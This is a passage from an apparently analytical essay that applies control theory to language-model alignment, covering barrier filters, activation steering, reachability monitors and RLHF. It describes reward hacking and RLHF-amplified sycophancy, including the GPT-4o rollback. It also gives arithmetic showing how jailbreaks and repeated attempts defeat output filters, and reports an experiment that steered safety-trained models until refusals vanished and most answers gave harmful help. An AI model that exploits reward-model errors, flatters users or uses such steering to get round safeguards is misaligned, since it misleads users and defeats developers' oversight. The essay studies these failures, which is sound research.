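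Checking every token also blocks sentences that start badly and end well, such as one that calls somebody clumsy before praising their ambition. Miyaoka and Inoue therefore tried generating three tokens at a time and checking h only at the end. They compared this with a method that draws several three-token continuations and keeps the best-scoring one. With two candidates at each step, 30% of the other method's texts were not positive, compared with none of the filter's. With five candidates, both methods produced only positive texts, but the filter took less than half as long.

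These filters are practical because developers can add, replace or switch them off without retraining the model. But they leave the model's own tendencies unchanged, and can even hide those tendencies from the people who train it.

### Decoding as optimal control

A barrier only keeps the text out of a forbidden region. Optimal control looks for the best answer according to a cost function, and Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space*, use it to choose a whole answer. *Pre-logits* are the activations that a network's last layer turns into a score for each possible next token. The controller adds a small list of numbers u(t) to the pre-logits at each step t, with some random noise around it, and tries to minimise

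−(average reward) + (λ/2σ²) · Σ|u(t)|².

The reward is a reward model's score for the finished answer, σ is the size of the noise, and λ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the original model. The second term penalises squared effort, like the u² in the one-variable problem that led to the gain of 0.618. That problem had a simple solution because the plant was linear. A language model isn't linear, so Kanai and colleagues adapt a sampling method that control engineers have used for autonomous driving.

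The controller starts with u = 0 and draws 32 random sequences of perturbations, each of which produces an answer. The reward model scores the answers, and the new u is an average of the perturbations, weighted towards those whose answers scored well. In the first round, with λ = 1, answers with rewards of −1, −2 and −3 would get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 (own calculation). The controller runs 32 such rounds and returns the best of the 1,024 answers. With a single round and λ close to zero, the method reduces to *best-of-n sampling*, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward.

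Best-of-n is therefore the most important comparison, and Kanai and colleagues also ran it with 1,024 answers. They tested 12 combinations of three models (Llama 3 8B, Vicuna 7B and Gemma 3 4B), two reward models and two sets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. Their method had the highest average reward in 11. The largest improvement over ordinary best-of-n was from −3.43 to −2.39, and the smallest was from −4.82 to −4.80. The paper reports improvements of up to about 40%, but percentages mean little here because the reward scale's zero point is arbitrary. In GPT-4's comparisons of answers from the two methods, the new method won more often than best-of-n in nine combinations, tied in two and lost more often in one. In the combination with the largest gain in reward, it won 53% of comparisons and lost 41%.

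It also beat RE-Control, an earlier method based on optimal control, by a wide margin in every combination. RE-Control requires a network trained in advance to predict the eventual reward, and the original version used 349,000 prompts for that training.

Perrier's case needs evidence like this, in which a method from optimal control beat a simple and widely used one on real models. But the advantage is modest and the method takes a lot of computation. One round of 32 answers, each 128 tokens long, took 7.75 seconds on a single server, so 32 rounds would take about four minutes for an answer of roughly a hundred words (own calculation). Best-of-n needs about as much computation in total, but it can generate all its answers at once given enough processors, whereas the new method has to finish each round before starting the next. Processing several prompts together reduces the gap in speed.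 In one such test with 32 answers per prompt, the new method took 7.4 seconds per prompt and best-of-n took 6.8, after the researchers grouped prompts of similar length.

Searching harder also favors answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose that the score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, and that both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 1,024 answers will on average have a quality of 2.3 and an error of 2.3 (own calculation). That answer is much better than usual, but only by half as much as its score suggests. The penalty on effort limits this by keeping answers close to what the model would have written anyway.

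### What the guarantee covers when h is learned

The barrier's guarantee holds only if the text starts out safe, there is always an allowed next step, and h correctly separates safe texts from unsafe ones. The first condition is easy to check, but only as accurately as h measures safety.

Control theorists have made progress on the second. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* proves that, in an idealised language model that evolves in continuous time, a controller acting only on the first token can use any function as a barrier, as long as the function meets some mild assumptions. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues describe a result of this kind for toxicity classifiers, and it holds for almost every choice of the model's weights. This generality is convenient, but it means the proof hardly depends on what the function h measures. A classifier trained on badly mislabelled examples could satisfy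 the same assumptions and come with the same guarantee.

The guarantee is weakest at the third condition. In their 2024 paper, Miyaoka and Inoue assumed an accurate classifier and reported that all the filtered texts were positive. One text that passed the blocklist contained the sentence "The world is too great and your work is too tiny." The filter had met its mathematical guarantee, because h was above zero. In their 2025 paper, they acknowledge that a perfect h is hard to build, and that their classifier was trained on complete texts but had to classify fragments. They compare the difficulty to that of building a good reward model. *BarrierSteer* (2026) instead learns its barriers from a model's hidden states, but people still have to label which states are safe.

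A designer can allow for small errors in h. In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation via Barrier Lyapunov Control*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out that ordinary barrier filters let a text come arbitrarily close to the toxicity threshold. In the example with h = 0.4, h could fall to 0.095 after five tokens, and if the classifier can be wrong by 0.1, the text may already be unsafe. Their filter keeps h a fixed distance from the threshold, and they have simulated it on a small transformer. A simple version for the example would apply the rule to h − 0.1 instead of h, so that h could fall from 0.4 to 0.325 at the first step and never below 0.1 (own calculations).

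Using this kind of margin is a form of robust control, and it requires a bound on the classifier's error. A developer might estimate that bound for ordinary text from labelled examples. But an attacker looks for text on which the classifier is confidently wrong, and there the error may be as large as h allows.

A filter that makes the model try again until an answer passes does badly under attack, even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. Suppose it catches 95% of harmful answers and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones. If 1% of the model's answers to ordinary users are harmful, the filter reduces this to about 0.05%. If a jailbreak makes 99% of the answers harmful, 84% of those that pass are still harmful. A filter that refuses after the first blocked answer would let a harmful one through in only 5% of attempts, but an attacker with 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of getting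 at least one (own calculations, treating attempts as independent). The developer would therefore also have to limit repeated attempts, which a barrier on a single text cannot do.

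## Can a model be steered through its internal activations?

*Activation steering* changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, while it runs. It acts earlier than an output filter, which can act only after the model has produced a candidate token. In the simplest version, a developer runs the model on two sets of prompts, say toxic and harmless ones, and averages the activations for each set. Subtracting the toxic average from the harmless one gives a *steering vector*. Adding a positive multiple of this vector to the activations during ordinary use tends to make the output less toxic.

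To describe this as control, take the list of activations for the latest token, its *hidden vector*, as the state z. Layer k turns z(k) into φₖ(z(k)), and the control input u(k) is whatever the developer adds:

z(k+1) = φₖ(z(k)) + u(k).

Here the layers are the time steps, so in a 32-layer network the controller can act about 32 times before each token. Other researchers watch a single layer and treat successive tokens as the time steps.

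A model's internal activations are in some ways ideal for control, because the controller can read the hidden vector exactly and move it anywhere. But it is hard to know where to move it and how the move will affect later layers.

### From fixed pushes to feedback

RE-Control, which Lingkai Kong and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats each token as a time step. A trained network predicts the eventual reward from the hidden vector, and the controller nudges the vector in the direction that raises the prediction fastest. A successor, *Pref-CTRL* (2026), also trains on pairs of answers labelled better and worse. It consistently beat RE-Control and matched a standard method of retraining on preferences, but it needs careful tuning, and its tests covered only single questions, not conversations.

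Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, use layers as time steps. They show that several popular steering methods amount to proportional controllers, which respond only to the present error and so leave some of it uncorrected. Suppose that each layer adds 0.1 to the error and the controller removes half of what is there:

e(k+1) = 0.5e(k) + 0.1.

The error then settles at 0.2 (own calculation). Nguyen and colleagues therefore use a full PID controller, whose integral term removes this lasting error and whose derivative term limits the overshoot. The error behaved as the theory predicts in both a small Qwen model and an untrained 150-layer network.

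But Nguyen and colleagues compute the error in advance, from averages over example prompts. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) object in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* that this makes the method effectively open-loop. In their tests, the method reduced toxic output from 5.1% to 0.7% on Llama-3-8B, but on Qwen-2.5-14B the rate was 3.5% with the method and 3.3% without steering. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) closes the loop for models that control robots by using the current error to set the strength of the push.

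### Linear optimal control, layer by layer

Skifstad and colleagues apply the linear-quadratic method that produced the gain of 0.618. That method needs a linear plant, but a network's layers are nonlinear. Over a short distance, a smooth curve is nearly a straight line. For example, φ(z) = z + 0.1z² has a slope of 1.2 at z = 1. The tangent line there is off by 0.001 after a move of 0.1 and by 0.1 after a move of 1 (own calculation), because the error grows with the square of the distance.

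For a hidden vector, the slope is a matrix A(k), called the *Jacobian*, which records how much each number leaving the layer changes when each number entering it changes slightly. Skifstad and colleagues average the activations over examples of the wanted behaviour, such as harmless prompts, and compute the Jacobians along that average path. For a small deviation δ from the path,

δ(k+1) ≈ A(k)δ(k) + u(k).

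The cost function penalises squared deviations and squared pushes, as before. Because a network has a last layer, the Riccati equation becomes a recursion that starts there and works backwards. In one variable, with A and all the cost weights equal to 1, the gains are 0.5 for the last push, 0.6 for the one before it, then 0.615, approaching 0.618 further back (own calculation). In a real network, each gain is a matrix K(k) that depends on how the later layers will stretch or shrink a push, a factor missing from simpler steering methods.

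The target comes from the steering vector. Let v(k) be its direction at layer k, scaled to length 1, and μ(k) its original length. The *feature strength* of a hidden vector is its component along v, written v·z. The controller aims for a strength of λμ(k), where λ is a dial that the user sets, and adds

u(k) = (λμ(k) − v·z(k)) · K(k)v(k).

If the target is 6, a text with a feature strength of 2 gets a push of 4 times Kv, a text at 5.5 gets 0.5 times Kv, and a text at 7 gets a push in the opposite direction. Simple steering would push all three equally. This is feedback because the push depends on the activations the model has just computed.

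Computing new Jacobians for every token would be far too slow, so Skifstad and colleagues compute the gains once and reuse them. Reusing them works only if each layer's Jacobian is similar across prompts.

### How far the linear approximation reaches

To check this, they drew 50 Jacobians per layer from the small model Gemma-2-2B and compared the directions in which each layer stretches its input most. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity for unrelated prompts reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers but was lower in the middle layers, where even prompts about the same subject scored only around 0.5. The other models showed a similar pattern. So the approximation is good in parts of the network and rough in others, and the controller relies on feedback to correct the error.

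A theorem limits how much error can build up. At each layer, the linearisation contributes at most (L/2)·δ², where δ is the deviation and L measures how sharply the layer curves. Suppose the controller alone multiplies a deviation by 0.382 at each step, as in the one-variable example. Any deviation below 1.24 is then sure to shrink if L = 1, but the limit falls to 0.124 if L = 10 (own calculations, ignoring other errors). Skifstad and colleagues do not give such a limit for a real network. They estimate L from the largest value in a sample of runs, so a rarer prompt could produce a larger value.

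In tests, the actual error stayed within the bound. For jailbreak-style prompts, and for Japanese prompts steered along a path computed for computer code, the linear approximation was less accurate and the bound looser, but tracking remained stable. These results are encouraging, but the theorem describes a controller that pulls the whole hidden vector back to the reference path, whereas the steering method corrects the error in a single direction. The bound therefore doesn't directly cover the controller used in the toxicity and truthfulness experiments.

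### Results and side effects

Skifstad and colleagues tested eight open models, with 1 to 70 billion weights. To measure toxicity, they had each model continue 1,000 prompts in each of five trials and used a separate classifier to judge the results. For comparison, they also built a simpler PID controller that follows the same target with the same run-time feedback but without the Jacobians. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations.

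| Model | Unsteered | Best earlier method | PID with run-time feedback | Linear optimal control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72 | 1.62 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.64 | 2.44 | 2.32 | 1.12 |

Optimal control had the lowest rate on all five. The paper describes the reductions as roughly 30-fold to over 50-fold, but in this table they range from 43-fold on Llama-3-8B to 5-fold on the 70-billion-parameter model (own calculations). Limited computing power restricted the tests on the two largest models, so it is unclear whether the method works less well on larger models or needed more tuning.

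It is easy to reduce toxicity by damaging the model, so Skifstad and colleagues also measured repetition, *perplexity* (how improbable the text is according to another language model) and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. On Qwen-2.5-14B, adding a fixed vector nearly matched optimal control on toxicity but lowered the model's MMLU score from 79 to 61, while optimal control left it at 79. On Qwen-2.5-3B, the PID controller raised perplexity from 9 to 376. Its texts were also less repetitive than the unsteered ones, presumably because incoherent text seldom repeats, so measuring repetition alone would not have revealed the damage.

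Stronger steering reduces toxicity but can make the text more repetitive. On a set of especially toxic prompts, unsteered Llama-3-8B gave toxic continuations 40% of the time, and 69% of the word pairs in its texts were distinct. The PID controller with steering strength λ = 2 reduced toxicity to 0.3%, but only 19% of the word pairs were distinct. Optimal control with λ = 2.5 reduced toxicity to 1.3%, with 55% distinct. However, the same λ steers more strongly under PID, so a fairer comparison is PID with λ = 1, which reduced toxicity to 2.7%, with 54% distinct. Optimal control was still better, but by much less than the comparison with PID at λ = 2 suggests.

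The side effects were worse for truthfulness. The models answered questions based on common misconceptions. Their score was the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so a model gained little by giving noncommittal answers.

| Model | Truthfulness score, unsteered → steered | Exam score, unsteered → steered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 49 → 68 | 52 → 49 |
| Llama-3-8B | 46 → 64 | 65 → 65 |
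| Qwen-2.5-14B | 53 → 76 | 79 → 72 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 55 → 85 | 83 → 75 |

The two largest gains came with the two largest losses of general ability. A model that gives more truthful answers to trick questions and gets more exam questions wrong has not simply become more honest. The PID controller made a different trade on the 32-billion model, scoring 79 for truthfulness and 79 on the exam. On Llama-3-8B, it came within a point of optimal control on both. (The truthfulness table also lists identical scores for two earlier methods on two different models, probably a copying error, so comparisons with those methods are unreliable.)

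These results support the case for feedback in Perrier's argument more clearly than the case for optimality. The PID controller, which uses no model of the system it controls, often performed nearly as well as optimal control. Optimal control did better mainly when the push was strong or the steered model was small.

The steering strength λ also meets Millidge's minimum standard for an actuator, which is that increasing it should move the system further. Toxicity fell with each increase in λ in all six models compared. When the researchers steered Llama-3-8B towards football and church together, raising λ from 0.5 to 2.5 increased the share of stories about football from 14% to 90%, and about church from 2% to 62%. But λ has no fixed units, and a developer has to find the right value for each concept by trial.

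### Penalising the change in probabilities

In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address the damage from strong steering. Like Kanai and colleagues, they add a vector u(t) to the pre-logits at each token, which changes the scores of all possible next tokens. Kanai and colleagues penalise the squared size of u. But two vectors of equal size can have very different effects, and a vector that adds the same amount to every token's score has no effect.

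Entesari and colleagues want to penalise the change in the model's probabilities, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. Computing its exact effect over a whole answer is difficult, because changing one token changes every later one. For a small push, however, the divergence at one token is approximately

½ · variance of the score changes,

where each token counts in proportion to its original probability. The formula gives a quadratic cost, as in classical optimal control, but with weights taken from the model instead of chosen by hand.

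Like the linearised layers, the formula is accurate only for small changes. If a token has a probability of 50% and the push raises its score by 1, the formula gives a divergence of 0.125, and the true value is 0.111. If the token has a probability of 1% and the push raises its score by 4, its probability rises to 36%. The formula then gives 0.08, but the true divergence is 0.99 (own calculations). The penalty can therefore badly underestimate the effect of a large push that makes a rare token likely, which is the sort of change a safety engineer would most want to notice. Entesari and colleagues prove that the approximation is accurate for small pushes and say that they have no guarantee for large ones.

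As in Kanai and colleagues' method, an evaluator scores each round of answers. The controller then changes u to increase the likelihood of the better answers' tokens minus the penalty. Depending on the model, it runs 16 rounds of 16 answers or 32 rounds of 32. With a reward model as the evaluator, the controller beat best-of-n sampling on all four models, which had 1.2 to 14 billion weights, and beat Kanai and colleagues' method on three. On programming problems, with unit tests as the evaluator, it beat best-of-n on two models and tied on the third. Kanai and colleagues' method did worse than best-of-n on two of those three, so its earlier advantage may not extend beyond reward models.

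Entesari and colleagues measured side effects using repetition, similarity in meaning between prompt and answer, and the KL divergence, which they measured on 100 prompts with the smallest model. Repetition and similarity stayed close to those of best-of-n.

| Method | Average reward | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 256 answers | 8.89 | not measured |
| Kanai and colleagues | 9.28 | 304 |
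| Steering without a penalty | 9.31 | 162 |
| Penalty on the squared size of u | 8.39 | 0.9 |
| Entesari and colleagues | 9.60 | 47.5 |

The new penalty gave the highest reward with less than a sixth of the divergence of Kanai and colleagues' method. The comparison with the squared-size penalty is less informative, because its divergence of 0.9 suggests it was set high enough to prevent almost any steering. The new penalty is also "minimally invasive" only in relative terms, with a divergence of 47.5. Picking the best of 256 answers can make no answer more than 256 times as likely as before, so its divergence cannot exceed ln 256, or about 5.5 (own calculation). The two figures are not strictly comparable, since Entesari and colleagues measured divergence along texts written by the original model, but 47.5 is still a large departure from that model.

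None of the three measures would detect a loss of knowledge or reasoning like the one the exam scores showed. That danger is smaller here because the controller computes new vectors for each prompt and then discards them. The method is also slow. On the smallest model, it took 49 seconds per prompt and best-of-n took 24, so best-of-n could have drawn twice as many answers in the same time.

### Predicting a bad ending

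The methods so far react to an error that already exists. Reachability analysis can also work backwards, from unsafe states to the earlier ones that lead to them. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, apply this to text. They watch the hidden vector at layer 20 after each token. They also define a safety margin ℓ, which is 0.5 minus the probability, according to a classifier, that the text so far is offensive. The value of a state is the smallest margin that the text will reach from there on:

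V(z(t)) = the minimum of ℓ over all later steps.

If the classifier's probabilities for the rest of a text will be 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4, the margins are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1, and V is the smallest of these, −0.2. The monitor can raise an alarm before the offensive passage appears, whereas the barrier filters on output text measure only how a token has already changed the score. A simpler version of the method learns only the final margin, here 0.1, so it would let the text through.

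Nobody can compute V directly, so Karnik and Bansal train a small network to predict it. The controller intervenes only when the prediction falls below a threshold. It then tries small random changes to the hidden vector and keeps the one with the best predicted value. On five models with 1.5 to 20 billion weights, they report earlier and more accurate warnings than RE-Control gives, and many fewer unsafe answers.

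In theory, V ≤ 0 means that harmful text is inevitable without intervention, but the learned V is an estimate with no bound on its error. The hidden vector at one layer is also not quite a state in the control theory sense, because the rest of the text depends on stored activations from all the earlier tokens, which grow with every token. Karnik and Bansal leave these activations out to keep the problem manageable, but two texts with the same hidden vector could still end differently if their stored activations differ. They also assume that the model always picks its most likely token, and most products do not work that way.

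### What this does to the complexity objection

These experiments answer part of the objection that networks are too large for control theory. The Riccati equation has about 8 million unknowns per layer when the state is a hidden vector of 4,000 numbers (own calculation), compared with 5 × 10¹⁷ when the state is a billion weights. The stored gains took up 2 gigabytes for Llama-3-8B and 6 for Qwen-2.5-32B, and steering slowed Llama-3-8B from 47 to 34 tokens per second. So an engineer can choose a state small enough to control, and the linear approximation is accurate enough for feedback to work.

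The evidence is thinner for the systems that worry alignment researchers most. The largest model in any of these studies has 70 billion weights and dates from 2024. Developers of the leading closed models seldom publish their size, but Kimi K2, an open model from 2025, has about a trillion weights. Like many recent large models, it also sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. A small push could switch a token to a different sub-network and make a layer's output jump, whereas the theorem about linearisation assumes that the output changes smoothly. The steered texts were also short, at most 100 tokens in the toxicity test and 50 in the truthfulness test. An agent that works for hours produces far more text, over which small errors can add up.

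### Controlling the score or the thing itself

Every controller in these studies keeps a proxy measure low. In Karnik and Bansal's work, a single classifier, trained on about 58 million tweets, defines the unsafe region, supplies the training signal for V and labels the steered answer as safe or unsafe. The experiment can therefore show that steering controls the classifier's score, but it provides little evidence about harm the classifier misses, such as polite and accurate instructions for poisoning somebody.

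Entesari and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their work, where the reward model that guides the search for preferred answers also grades the results. On unit tests, which are closer to what a user wants from a program, the gains over best-of-n were 3.6, 2.2 and 0 percentage points, but the same tests had also guided the search.

Skifstad and colleagues separated steering from evaluation more fully. They derived their steering vectors from toxicity ratings supplied with a set of prompts, and used a separate classifier to judge the output. The same vectors reduced Llama-3-8B's toxicity from 7.2% to 0.2% on a different collection of internet comments. This is good evidence that the controller affects toxic language in general, not just one classifier's scores.

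Their experiment on refusals shows that steering can still control the proxy (the refusal rate) while often missing the target (harmful help). They steered safety-trained models towards answering harmful requests, as an attacker with access to the weights might. On Gemma-2-9B, refusals fell from 100% to zero, but the model gave the harmful help requested in only 14% of cases. In the rest, it went off topic or gave useless answers. When the researchers steered the activations of every token instead of only the last one, the model gave the requested help in 77% of cases, and the refusal rate stayed at zero.

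## Can human values serve as the target?

The steering experiments all needed a number to raise or lower, which in most cases came from a classifier or a reward model. To use control theory for alignment in general, and not just to keep a model polite, someone has to express what people value as such a number. RLHF is the best-known attempt, and researchers have measured its failures in some detail.

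### The reward model as a sensor

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a version of RLHF in which developers first train the language model on examples of good answers. People then compare pairs of its answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they will choose.

The reward model is the sensor in this control loop, but the loop has no set-point. A thermostat set to 68°F stops heating when the room reaches that temperature, but RLHF has no score that counts as good enough, so training keeps optimizing for a higher score until something else limits it.

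Developers usually fit the reward model's scores with the *Bradley–Terry model*. If r(y) is the score of answer y, the probability that a person prefers y to another answer y′ is

1 / (1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y))).

If one answer scores one point higher than another, raters choose it 73% of the time, and with a three-point lead they choose it 95% of the time (own calculation). The score therefore predicts what raters will choose, which differs from what is good whenever the raters are mistaken, hurried or flattered.

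A penalty on departure from the original model holds RLHF back. For each prompt, developers maximise

average of r(y) − β · (KL divergence of the new model from the original).

The penalty keeps the model's answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable. A smaller β weakens the penalty, so training pushes the model harder toward high reward scores.

We can work out the best possible result. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the original model gives answer y, and π(y) the probability that the new model gives it. The objective is then the sum over all answers of

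π(y) · [ r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) ].

Adding a little probability to answer y changes this sum at the rate r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) − β. At the optimum the rate must be the same for every answer, because otherwise one could gain by moving probability from an answer with a low rate to one with a high rate. Setting the rate equal to a constant and solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

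where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. RLHF thus multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. Real training only approximates this. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, credit the formula to earlier work that includes a 2006 paper by Emanuel Todorov, a researcher in optimal control, so the link between RLHF and control theory is more than an analogy.

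Suppose that the original model gives a good answer with probability 0.9 and a flattering but false one with probability 0.1. The reward model wrongly scores the false answer 1 and the good answer 0. With β = 0.5, the weights are 0.1 × e² = 0.74 for the false answer and 0.9 for the good one, so the probability of the false answer rises to 0.45. With β = 0.1, the weights are about 2,203 and 0.9, and that probability rises to 0.9996. In both cases the controller works perfectly. An original model that seldom gives the false answer offers some protection, but not against strong optimization. If the false answer's original probability were 0.0001, it would stay below 0.001 at β = 0.5 but reach 0.69 at β = 0.1 (own calculations).

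### Goodhart's law

*Goodhart's law* is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The formula explains how this can happen even when the measure was good to begin with.

In a simple example, a prompt has three possible answers. An ordinary answer has a true value of 0 and an excellent one has a true value of 1, and the reward model scores both correctly. A fake answer, which imitates excellence, has a true value of −2 but a score of 1.5. The original model gives the fake answer once in 1,000 times, so developers who checked the reward model on the original model's answers would find it right 99.9% of the time. The table shows what happens as they reduce β (own calculations).

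| β | Excellent answers | Fake answers | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.4% | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 81% | 6% | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 40% | 60% | 1.30 | −0.79 |
| 0.05 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 1.50 | −1.99 |

At first, the score and the true value rise together. Then the true value collapses while the score keeps rising, so anyone watching only the score would see nothing wrong.

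In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern in language models of the GPT-3 generation. Human labels are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights as a stand-in for people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and tracked the large model's score, which they called the *gold* score.

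The gold score rose and then fell, both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling. For best-of-n, it followed the formula

gold score = d(a − bd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b depend on the reward model. If a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers, and any further search does harm (own calculation with invented numbers). Gao and colleagues settled on the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

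Random error in the scores can't explain the fall. In the earlier example of choosing the best of 1,024 answers, half of the winning score was error and half was real quality. Gao and colleagues prove that with independent bell-curve noise, the true score would keep rising, but more slowly than the measured one. So the reward models must have made errors of another kind, such as large mistakes about rare answers like the fake one in the table.

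More data and larger reward models gave better results, although a reward model trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion weights did not exploit the reward model noticeably more than one with 1.2 billion. The penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early. If that holds generally, raising β limits how far training goes but does not lead to a higher gold score than early stopping would. Gao and colleagues warn, however, that the result may depend on their training settings.

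### What later measurements added

The rise and fall occurs across many methods. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that it also appears when developers choose among finished answers and when they train directly on people's choices without a separate reward model.

A control engineer would respond by measuring again. In iterated RLHF, developers repeat the training cycle and retrain the reward model each time. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated this, again with a large "gold" reward model in place of people. Over-optimisation decreased over successive rounds as the retrained reward models came closer to the gold model. The improvement began to level off after three rounds, and over-optimisation never disappeared completely. Feedback therefore helps with Goodhart's law, at least when an accurate judge is available in every round.

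How far is it safe to push with a given amount of data? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit for a simplified case in which the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. After M comparisons, and with a KL divergence of at most K, the average improvement cannot exceed

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ),

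where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K is larger than the logarithm, extra pushing gains nothing, so the safe amount of pressure grows with the logarithm of the data. That is extremely slow. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Somebody who had 1,000 comparisons and wanted to double the ceiling would need about 8 trillion (own calculations).

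The experiments were consistent with this. Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion weights as the gold standard and trained smaller ones on up to 300,000 comparisons. A curve proportional to √(ln M), plus a constant, explained 97–99% of the variation in the best gold score when the labels had no noise, and 95–96% when noise had reversed about a third of them. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. They used no human labels, and they only selected or reweighted a language model's answers instead of training it against the scores. Their theorem also assumes that the pairs to compare are fixed in advance, so it does not cover collecting new comparisons where the reward model seems weakest, as a feedback controller might.

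Making reward models more accurate is not always enough, as Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. Their reward models were language models that compared two stories and named the better one. Some answered immediately, and others reasoned in writing first. The gold standard was a larger judge trained on Reddit votes on stories, and its choices matched those votes 79% of the time.

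The judges that reasoned were more accurate at every size on a fixed set of human-written stories. But when Raychev and colleagues used the judges to train story-writing models, the judges that answered immediately produced the better writer in seven of eight matched comparisons. In one experiment, training raised a reasoning judge's accuracy from 60% to 83%. The writer trained with the improved judge rose to a gold rating of 803 and then fell to 501. By the same point, a writer trained with the original judge had reached 542.

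The gold standard is itself a learned model that may misjudge unusual stories, and a follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. Raychev and colleagues also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so written reasoning may not be the cause. Still, the experiment shows a difference between a reward model and a thermometer. An engineer can calibrate a thermometer once and then install it, because heating a room doesn't search for temperatures that the thermometer misreads. Optimising a model against a reward model does search for the reward model's errors, so accuracy measured before training may be a poor guide to accuracy afterwards.

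### The sycophancy rollback

The best-documented failure of this kind in a widely used product happened at OpenAI in 2025. On Friday 25 April, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night as a quick remedy, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

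OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a longer explanation, which the company calls an early assessment. The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to the model's memory and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy down.

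The exponential in the RLHF formula makes this sort of accident easy. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.4 points higher than a flattering one, both start out equally likely, and β = 0.1. The flattering answer then appears 1.8% of the time. A change that raises its score by 0.15 points increases this to 7.6%, which a tester could easily miss. Three such changes together increase it to 62% (own calculation with invented numbers).

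When OpenAI tested the update, its automated evaluations generally looked good, and people in a small trial seemed to like the new version. But the trial relied on thumbs ratings, stated preferences and patterns of use. Like the new reward, it mostly measured whether people liked the answers at the time, so it shared the sensor's error and couldn't reveal it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company's pre-release tests didn't include one for sycophancy. OpenAI gave the positive results more weight than the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

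Shapira and colleagues offer a general account of such a shift, in which RLHF increases agreement with false beliefs when the original model's agreeing answers tend to receive higher reward. To see how often this happens, they took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a reply, and for each one had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave agreement the higher average score on about 30–40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger samples amplified the reward model's existing preference, making the output more sycophantic on those prompts and more truthful on the others.

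They also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, because raters tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs. Nobody has tested this directly, but ChatGPT's thumbs buttons collect ratings from the person who wrote the prompt.

RLHF may not be the only cause of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed and attributes part of the confusion to how researchers measure sycophancy. They often use the rate at which a model changes its answer after a user disagrees. That rate depends both on how strongly the user's claim influences the model and on how strongly the model favored its original answer, and later training changes the second far more than the first.

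Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the two-answer example, the right penalty is 1, which equals the false answer's undeserved lead in reward and returns that answer to its original probability of 0.1 (own calculation from their formula). They prove that, of all the ways to prevent an increase in sycophancy, this one changes the result of RLHF least. But it needs a detector for agreement with false beliefs, which is another sensor, and they warn that a model trained against the detector may learn to exploit its errors.

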